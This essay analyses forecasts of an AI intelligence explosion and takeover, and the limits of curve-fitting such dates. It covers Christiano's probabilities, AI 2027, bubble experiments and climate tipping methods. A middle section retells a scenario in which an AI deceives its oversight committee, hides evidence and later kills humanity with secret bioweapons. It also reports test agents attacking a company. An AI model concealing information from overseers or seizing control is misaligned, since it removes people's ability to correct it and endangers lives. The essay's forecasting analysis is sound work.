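In his first lecture, Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months". BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes a longer window of "six to 18 months" from his second lecture. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and run things as humans do today, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He gave more precise numbers in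 his interview with Patel, which Zvi quotes.

| Claim | Probability | Condition | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 3–12 months | None given | None stated | Humanity no longer controls its future |
| Christiano, one year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None stated | Loss of control |
| Christiano, one year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go full speed ahead | Loss of control |
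| Christiano, one year | About one in three | No slowing | Superintelligence exists |
| Christiano, three years | "High" | Allows for realistic policy responses | AI takeover |
| Christiano, no date | "Something like a coin flip" | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | AI takeover |

The one-in-three figure is about what AI could do, and a system able to overthrow a government might not try. If takeover required superintelligence and had a 50% chance of happening once superintelligence existed, the chance of takeover within a year would be about 17%, which is consistent with "significantly more than 10%". But these probabilities did not come from a growth equation. Christiano says that he has no quantitative model or comparable past cases, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion.

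Lifland's sentence is almost impossible to refute as it stands, because he claims only that the event "might" happen. Readers also disagree about what the event is. Thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who points out that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. The reasoning behind the worry is easier to test. If no company has an AI that can replace its human researchers by November 2027, even though nobody has slowed development much, the expected route to losing control will not have appeared. Successfully shutting down and replacing the most capable systems would also count against the claim, if those systems had the means to resist. If the industry pauses, the claim will remain untested.

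A year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against Christiano's 10% estimate. Someone who gave takeover a 1% chance would have expected such a year with 99% probability and Christiano with about 90%, so it would favour the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. If a year at full speed did not produce superintelligence, that would be somewhat stronger evidence against his one-in-three estimate. A better test is whether machine learning follows mathematics, as he expects. He argues that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade. If AI research shows no comparable jump in 2027 despite the companies' efforts, his case for the near term will be much weaker.

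Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. The article also quotes Christiano on a "reasonable chance" that within six months there is "a disaster that kills very large numbers of people" or an overthrow of the government. It calls an overthrow by May 2027 an outlier view even among people who fear extreme risks, most of whom think those risks are a few years away. Lifland and Christiano both revised their views partly because of METR's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent warnings would be.

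### Control lost in 2027, visible harm in 2030

The story in *AI 2027* shows why waiting for visible harm may be a poor test. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes the crucial steps from the ending in which people die. In November 2027, 400,000 copies of an AI called Agent-5 work together at the leading company. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans, and it makes sure that no evidence appears that would lead the oversight committee to stop the project.

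From then on the outcome is more or less fixed, but life continues. By early 2030 robot factories have filled the zones set aside for them, and an AI called Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons it has secretly spread. The first unmistakable harm comes more than two and a half years after the point of no return.

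During those years, a loyal AI and a deceptive one would produce the same reassuring reports and booming robot economy, so good news would not be evidence for either possibility. By the time the two cases look different, nobody can act on the difference. The point of no return also doesn't correspond to a particular growth rate, because it comes when Agent-5 controls what its overseers know.

This assumes that the AI hides its intentions almost perfectly. Less capable systems would presumably try to take over earlier and get caught. Something similar happened in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and were caught. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Such failures give people a chance to respond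 before it is too late. Ord objects that an explosion could skip the stage at which systems are dangerous enough to attempt a takeover but too clumsy to succeed.

### Whether steady progress is just as dangerous

Noah Smith doubts that the debate about an explosion matters much. He argues in Noahpinion that AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even at the current steady pace, and that it isn't obvious why an explosion would be more dangerous or even look different. He notes that nobody counts AI's leap in mathematics as an explosion, although it took only about three years. He also thinks slowing down would achieve little. If an explosion is possible, halving the speed of progress might move it from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037, and he doesn't believe that anyone could stop progress completely.

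Smith himself concedes that slowing AI could give alignment research time to catch up if progress is steady, whereas an explosion would leave that research behind immediately. This weakens the claim that the two cases are equally dangerous, because it means speed affects the danger. Ord's warnings about bigger jumps and wider leads also apply mainly to an explosion. Two extra years may also matter a lot. They would reverse the result in the earlier example, where safety research finished four months too late.

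Smith is right that a dangerous level of capability doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. Christiano partly agrees. According to BetaKit, he said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could within four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. If he is right about that trend, evidence against an explosion, such as Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google, would mean people have more time to prepare, but the danger would remain.

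## Why the calculations are hard to test, and which tests are possible

Most of the growth calculations behind these warnings have dates that are still in the future or thresholds that nobody can measure precisely. The table compares the main calculations as of November 2026.

| Calculation | Quantity modelled | Source of the acceleration | Decisive assumption | Date or threshold | Result so far |
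|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population equation, 1960 | World population | Cooperation between people | The growth rate keeps rising with population | Infinite on 13 November 2026 | Failed; growth has slowed since the 1960s |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Research community of people and machines | Machines make computing cheaper | Someone finds a general theory of problem solving | About 2036 | Not yet due |
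| Roodman, 2020 | World output | Output reinvested in growth | One law covers 12,000 years | Median of 2047 | Growth below the model's predictions since 1960 |
| Jones and Tonetti's faster case, 2026 | Income | Automation produces ideas, which produce automation | The whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did | Infinite around 2060 | Too early to tell |
| LessWrong hyperbola, 2025 | METR's time horizon | None specified | The exponent q is 3 | Infinite on 15 November 2026 | Failed |
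| AI 2027 model, April 2025 | Time horizon and research speed | Easier doublings, and AI that speeds up research | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Superhuman coder in 2027–2028 | Not yet due; its authors have replaced the model |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Software efficiency | Automated researchers | Returns to human research carry over to AI | r above 1 | Estimates from 0.5 to 2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Capabilities index | AI makes research more productive | Engineers judge their time savings correctly | 15% more productivity per index point | About 9% |
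| METR's study of Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic's capabilities index | AI assistance in research | Equal steps on the index are equal progress | None | 1.9 times the earlier speed (1.5 to 2.8) |

Only two of the predicted dates have passed, and both calculations failed, although each had matched new data for a while. Waiting to test the others could take until 2060. To get an answer sooner, a forecaster has to look at the shape of growth so far, which usually can't show whether a calculation is right.

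### Why early data cannot settle the curve

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and becomes infinite after ten years:

x = 10/(10 − t)

Exponential growth is a straight line on a log scale. To test whether a quantity observed up to some date is growing exponentially, an observer can draw a straight line on that scale between the first and last data points and check how far the data fall below it at the midpoint.

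Suppose each measurement is typically off by 10%. With one measurement each at the start, middle and end, the estimated gap is typically off by about 12%. The fourth column shows the true gap divided by that error. The last column gives the number of evenly spaced measurements at which the typical error in the estimated bend would be half the size of the bend.

| Observed until | x has reached | Gap below the line at the midpoint | Gap divided by its typical error | Measurements needed |
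|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 3 | 1.4 | 1.6% | 0.1 | About 1,800 |
| t = 6 | 2.5 | 9.6% | 0.8 | About 40 |
| t = 9 | 10 | 42.5% | 4.5 | 3 |

After three years, the observer has almost no chance of noticing that growth is hyperbolic. After six years, detecting it takes about 40 good measurements, and AI 2027 had 11 from METR. After nine years the bend is easy to see, but only one year is left.

Real errors are often much larger than 10%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 could easily be off by almost a factor of two. With errors that large, three measurements would not reveal the bend even at t = 9. An error that affects every measurement equally doesn't matter, because it only moves the whole curve up or down. But if the error changes over time, for instance because the newer tests are easier for AI, it can create a bend or hide one.

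Showing that growth is accelerating still doesn't give the date. The curve (1 − t/16.3)^(−2) also starts at 1 and reaches 2.5 at t = 6, but it becomes infinite more than six years after x does. At the midpoint the two curves differ by only 5%, about half the gap between x and the straight line, so telling them apart takes roughly four times as many measurements as telling x from the straight line.

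### Obstacles that more measurements would not remove

The shape of growth depends on the scale used to measure it. If x is the average number of tasks a machine attempts per failure, much as in Ord's example, its failure rate is 1/x = 1 − t/10, which falls in a straight line from 100% to zero over ten years. Over the same period, x accelerates towards a singularity.

Even moving the zero point can change the result. The next table shows the effect of adding a positive or negative constant to an index that doubles every year.

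| Index | Three yearly values | Growth in the first year | Growth in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 20, 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 points added | 20, 30, 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 points subtracted | 5, 15, 35 | 200% | 133% |

The yearly gains are identical, but growth is exponential in the first row, superexponential in the second and slower than exponential in the third. This makes it hard to measure the growth exponent p from test scores. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p by how much faster capability improves when it is 1% higher. They claim that rescaling individual test results doesn't affect the estimate. But their scale sets capability to zero on a chosen reference date, and on that date the formula gives p = 0 whatever the shape of the curve. Changing the reference date would change the values of p for the same progress. They recommend repeating the estimate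 with two separate sets of tests, which would expose some errors of this kind.

The two studies also use "hyperbola" for different curves because they use different scales. Epoch AI fitted its curves to the logarithm of METR's horizon, while the LessWrong study used hours, so Epoch AI's hyperbola is much steeper. Poor results for one don't count directly against the other.

A mechanism can also change outside the range of the data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the example of an epidemic, which grows exponentially until few people are left to infect. In a simple model, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of people already infected. After 100 cases it has fallen by 1% in a town of 10,000 and by 0.001% in a city of ten million. The early case counts are practically the same in both places, so even someone who knows that the curve will eventually flatten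 can't tell from them whether the epidemic will end at thousands of cases or millions.

Some of the data that could reveal such limits are secret, like the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

Many forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but adds that governments could stop the companies or the companies could stop themselves. A slowdown is a real possibility. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary one, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed. If companies slow down a little and the predicted AI doesn't arrive, critics will say the forecast was wrong, and the forecasters will reply that their assumption wasn't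 met. Forecasters can avoid this dispute by defining a slowdown in advance, for example as growth in training compute below a stated rate, and publishing a second forecast for that case.

A warning can change the event it predicts. If a respected analyst announces that cotton prices will crash in December, traders may sell in November, and the December crash never happens. A forecast can also help make itself come true. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace. Chip companies used the trend to set their research targets, which helped keep it going.

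Finally, a forecaster can replace a date with a later one, as Yakovenko did for population. Revising a date is reasonable when new data arrive, but if the forecaster responds to every miss only by moving the date back, no observation can count against the model. Another reader asked the AI Futures Project whether anyone could test its December 2025 model before an automated coder arrived or 2031 ended, and suggested smaller milestones with a named forecaster for each. The project told a third reader that its uncertainty should normally shrink over a year, but could grow if events moved more slowly than expected, because later dates are more spread out. Slow progress could therefore make the forecast harder to refute.

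### Sealed forecasts of financial bubbles

Didier Sornette, who with Anders Johansen fitted a singularity to world population, also applies finite-time singularities to markets. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, define a bubble as a period of unsustainable growth in which a price rises faster than exponentially. Traders imitate each other, so a rising price attracts buyers who push it up further. The usual formula for the price P is

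ln P = A + B|t − t_c|^α + C|t − t_c|^α cos(ω ln|t − t_c| + φ)

where t_c is the most likely date for the end of the bubble. If B is negative and α is between 0 and 1, the price stays finite at t_c, but the growth rate given by the B term becomes infinite. The cosine adds swings that come faster and faster as t_c approaches.

In November 2009 Sornette's group at ETH Zurich began testing its forecasts under rules that limited its own room for hindsight. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, describe the procedure:

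1. Write each forecast in a document and keep it private.
2. Publish the document's digital fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from the file. Any change to the file produces a different string.
3. Announce when the document will appear.
4. Release all the forecasts on that date, whether they succeeded or failed.

Researchers who work this way can't hide their failures or adjust a prediction after the event. Secrecy also keeps the forecast from moving the market. The results of the first round came out in May 2010. Each window in the table is the period in which the group gave that bubble a 60% chance of ending.

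| Asset | Window | What happened | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 October – 29 November 2009 | Growth stopped | Success |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 – 16 January 2010 | Growth slowed from 20% to 9% a year, but before the forecast | The bubble had just ended |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 – 25 February 2010 | Price fell 13% in 68 days | Success |
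| Cotton | 31 December 2009 – 16 March 2010 | Price fell 12%, then recovered | Partial success or failure |

The fingerprints worked, but the scoring was loose because Sornette and colleagues had not defined success beforehand, as they admitted they would have liked to. A fall, a plateau or a slowdown could all count as the end of a bubble. The biggest fall in the Brazilian index came about two weeks after even the wider 90% window had closed, so that forecast succeeded only on other measures, such as the share of days on which the index rose. For gold, the 90% window was almost eleven months long, and it is not surprising for a price that has been rising quickly to have some kind of correction in that time.

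A second round, also called *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), covered seven bubbles and gave dates for four. In the third round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles and gave dates for 25. They scored each forecast as −1, 0 or 1, on a scale they called "somewhat subjective", and at least 15 of the 25 dates got the top score.

This is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the successes are close to being one success. Markets fell together, and at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data in the analysis. The assets without such a correction included Starbucks, United Rentals, F5 Networks and the Jakarta share index, and of these four only F5 got the top score for its date. A fair test would also have scored the same dates for assets that the method had not picked, because if those fell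 just as often, the method added nothing.

Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, suggests fitting Sornette's formula to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, because this can show the formula is wrong before the date it predicts. If the fitted α is 1 or more, growth isn't heading for a singularity. If the data don't show swings that come faster and faster, the comparison with bubbles doesn't hold. Runchey did not fit the curve, because METR's series is too short to estimate the formula's seven constants, but promised in writing to drop the hypothesis if a competent fit failed within a year.

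More forecasters should make such promises. But the financial record shows that the remaining condition, a "regime change" by a given date, needs a precise definition. Runchey also expects the horizon to stop being finite at t_c, but in the formula it stays finite as long as α is positive.

### Climate dates for systems that cannot tip

Market corrections happen often, so forecasters can test a method on many of them. But Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, calls human-caused climate tipping a "zero-shot" prediction problem, because there are no earlier events of the same kind on which to test a method. He concludes that forecasters first need a very strong theory. The same applies to AI, because an intelligence explosion would also be the first of its kind.

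As some systems approach a tipping point, they take longer to recover from small disturbances. Their fluctuations then tend to grow, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. Climate forecasters look for these signs of declining stability in past data and can extrapolate them to the date when the system would stop recovering.

In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) predicted that the ocean currents that carry warm water north through the Atlantic would collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. The prediction assumes that their model is approximately correct.

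Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*. They applied three forecasting methods to 10,000 simulated data series from a system with a drifting average and increasingly persistent noise. The system cannot tip, so the correct answer was that no tipping date exists.

| Method | How often it gave a tipping date |
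|---|---|
| Extrapolate the similarity between successive measurements | About three-quarters of the time |
| Extrapolate the speed of recovery, allowing for changes in the noise | About half the time |
| Fit the Ditlevsens' tipping model | Always |

The Ditlevsens' method was the best of the three when the simulated system matched its assumptions. But it assumes a future tipping point, so it gives a date even for a system that can't tip. Singularity fits have the same flaw. If someone fits C/(t_S − t)^q with q fixed at 3 to exponentially growing data, the best fit always has a finite blow-up date. Anyone who publishes such a date should first run the method on simulated exponential data and report the resulting dates.

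Ben-Yami and colleagues then applied the Ditlevsens' method to several records of sea surface temperature. Depending on the record, the predicted collapse fell between the 2000s and the 3000s. With other ways of inferring the currents' strength from temperature, the range extended beyond the year 4700, and some estimates were infinite. The method also assumes that the pressure on the currents grows at a constant rate. Ben-Yami and colleagues note that carbon dioxide would follow the required path only in an extreme scenario without any climate policy, so the Ditlevsens' date also assumes that no one acts to slow emissions.

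They consider it much safer to detect a loss of stability than to date a collapse. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, used a physical sign instead of the statistical ones. They simulated a collapse in a detailed climate model and found that the fresh water the currents carry across the southern edge of the Atlantic reaches a minimum beforehand. In the same simulation, the statistical signs depended on which period the researchers analysed. The physical sign suggests that the real currents are heading towards a tipping point.

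Scientists have also tried their methods on ancient events. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes eight such studies by Dakos and colleagues, one of which gives an excellent prediction of the Earth's shift from a tropical to an icehouse climate about 34 million years ago. This is evidence that the warning signs can appear. However, when researchers choose only records that contain a tipping event, they can measure how often a method misses one but not how often it raises a false alarm. Greenhouse gases are also rising quickly compared with how fast ice sheets and deep oceans change, so the ancient cases may be a poor guide.

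### Tests for AI forecasts

AI forecasters have no past intelligence explosions to observe, but they can fit curves to early data and score them on later data, as Epoch AI did. Epoch AI also checked whether removing a single observation would change which curve scored best.

Three of four measures of AI capability showed acceleration and the fourth did not, a difference that a single measure would have missed. The three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth is based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their training on such conditions. WeirdML might also have missed a change, because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Still, acceleration on some tests doesn't establish that AI is accelerating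 generally.

Forecasters can also register rival predictions for the same quantity. Suppose the time horizon now doubles every four months. The next table compares steady doubling with AI 2027's original assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Time from now | Growth if doublings stay at four months | Growth if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.9 times |
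| 12 months | 8 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 415 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 3.8 million times |
| 40 months | 1,024 times | Infinite |

After a year, a twofold error would hide the difference between the two predictions. After two years they differ more than sixfold, so a test of similar accuracy could probably distinguish them 16 months before the blow-up date. But METR would need much longer tasks, because even the slower forecast rises from 12 hours to 768 hours, which is more than four months of full-time work.

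Another option is to test a model's forecast of an intermediate quantity used to calculate its final date. When the AI Futures Project released its December 2025 model, Kokotajlo told a reader that he was eager for real data on how much AI was already speeding up research, to compare with the model's predictions. METR's study provided such data within a year, and the August 2026 version of the model did badly because it was too cautious. The test was useful because the prediction was made before the result was known, and the result came before the milestone.

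Measuring an intermediate quantity helps test a model only if rival models predict different values for it. A doubling of research speed, for example, fits both a self-sustaining loop and a weaker one. If a company stopped increasing its staff, computing power and budget for a year or two, research would keep accelerating only if the loop were self-sustaining. No company is likely to run this experiment deliberately, but a shortage of chips or money could create similar conditions. Forecasters could register their models' predictions for that case now.

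Digital fingerprints could make secret data somewhat more useful too. The information Anthropic redacted to avoid helping competitors should lose much of its value to them within a few years. Anthropic could publish fingerprints of the evidence and its own forecasts today and release the documents later. Outsiders would still have to wait, but they would know nobody had rewritten the documents in the meantime.

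### Whether to act on an untested date

Some people think an untestable date can still justify precautions. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* notes that nobody can validate a tipping prediction until the event has happened. If the event is a catastrophe, confirmation comes too late. The Ditlevsens argue that the Atlantic currents matter too much for people to ignore the warning signs. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader recommended planning for the original AI 2027 dates even after the authors had moved their forecasts later, because preparing too late would be much worse than preparing too early.

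Suppose a precaution has a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 times as much as the precaution. The precaution is then worth taking if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.2%. Uncertainty about the date doesn't weaken this reasoning, and a wide range of possible dates includes early ones.

The objection is that the 0.2% needs a basis, and an untested equation can't provide one. If the imagined loss is large enough, almost any story about a catastrophe justifies almost any precaution. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies. Aschenbrenner's argument that stagnation is dangerous would justify speeding up if someone gave it a small probability and a large enough loss. False alarms may also lead people to ignore the next warning.

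The case for precaution is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and useful whenever the danger arrives, such as independent measurement of AI research speed or regular tests that operators can shut a system down. Timing matters much more for expensive measures. A one-year halt to training could be very valuable if the danger is a year away and safety researchers use the time well, but it might achieve little if the danger is thirty years away. Governments that have to choose between such measures need probabilities from forecasters whose earlier predictions they can check.
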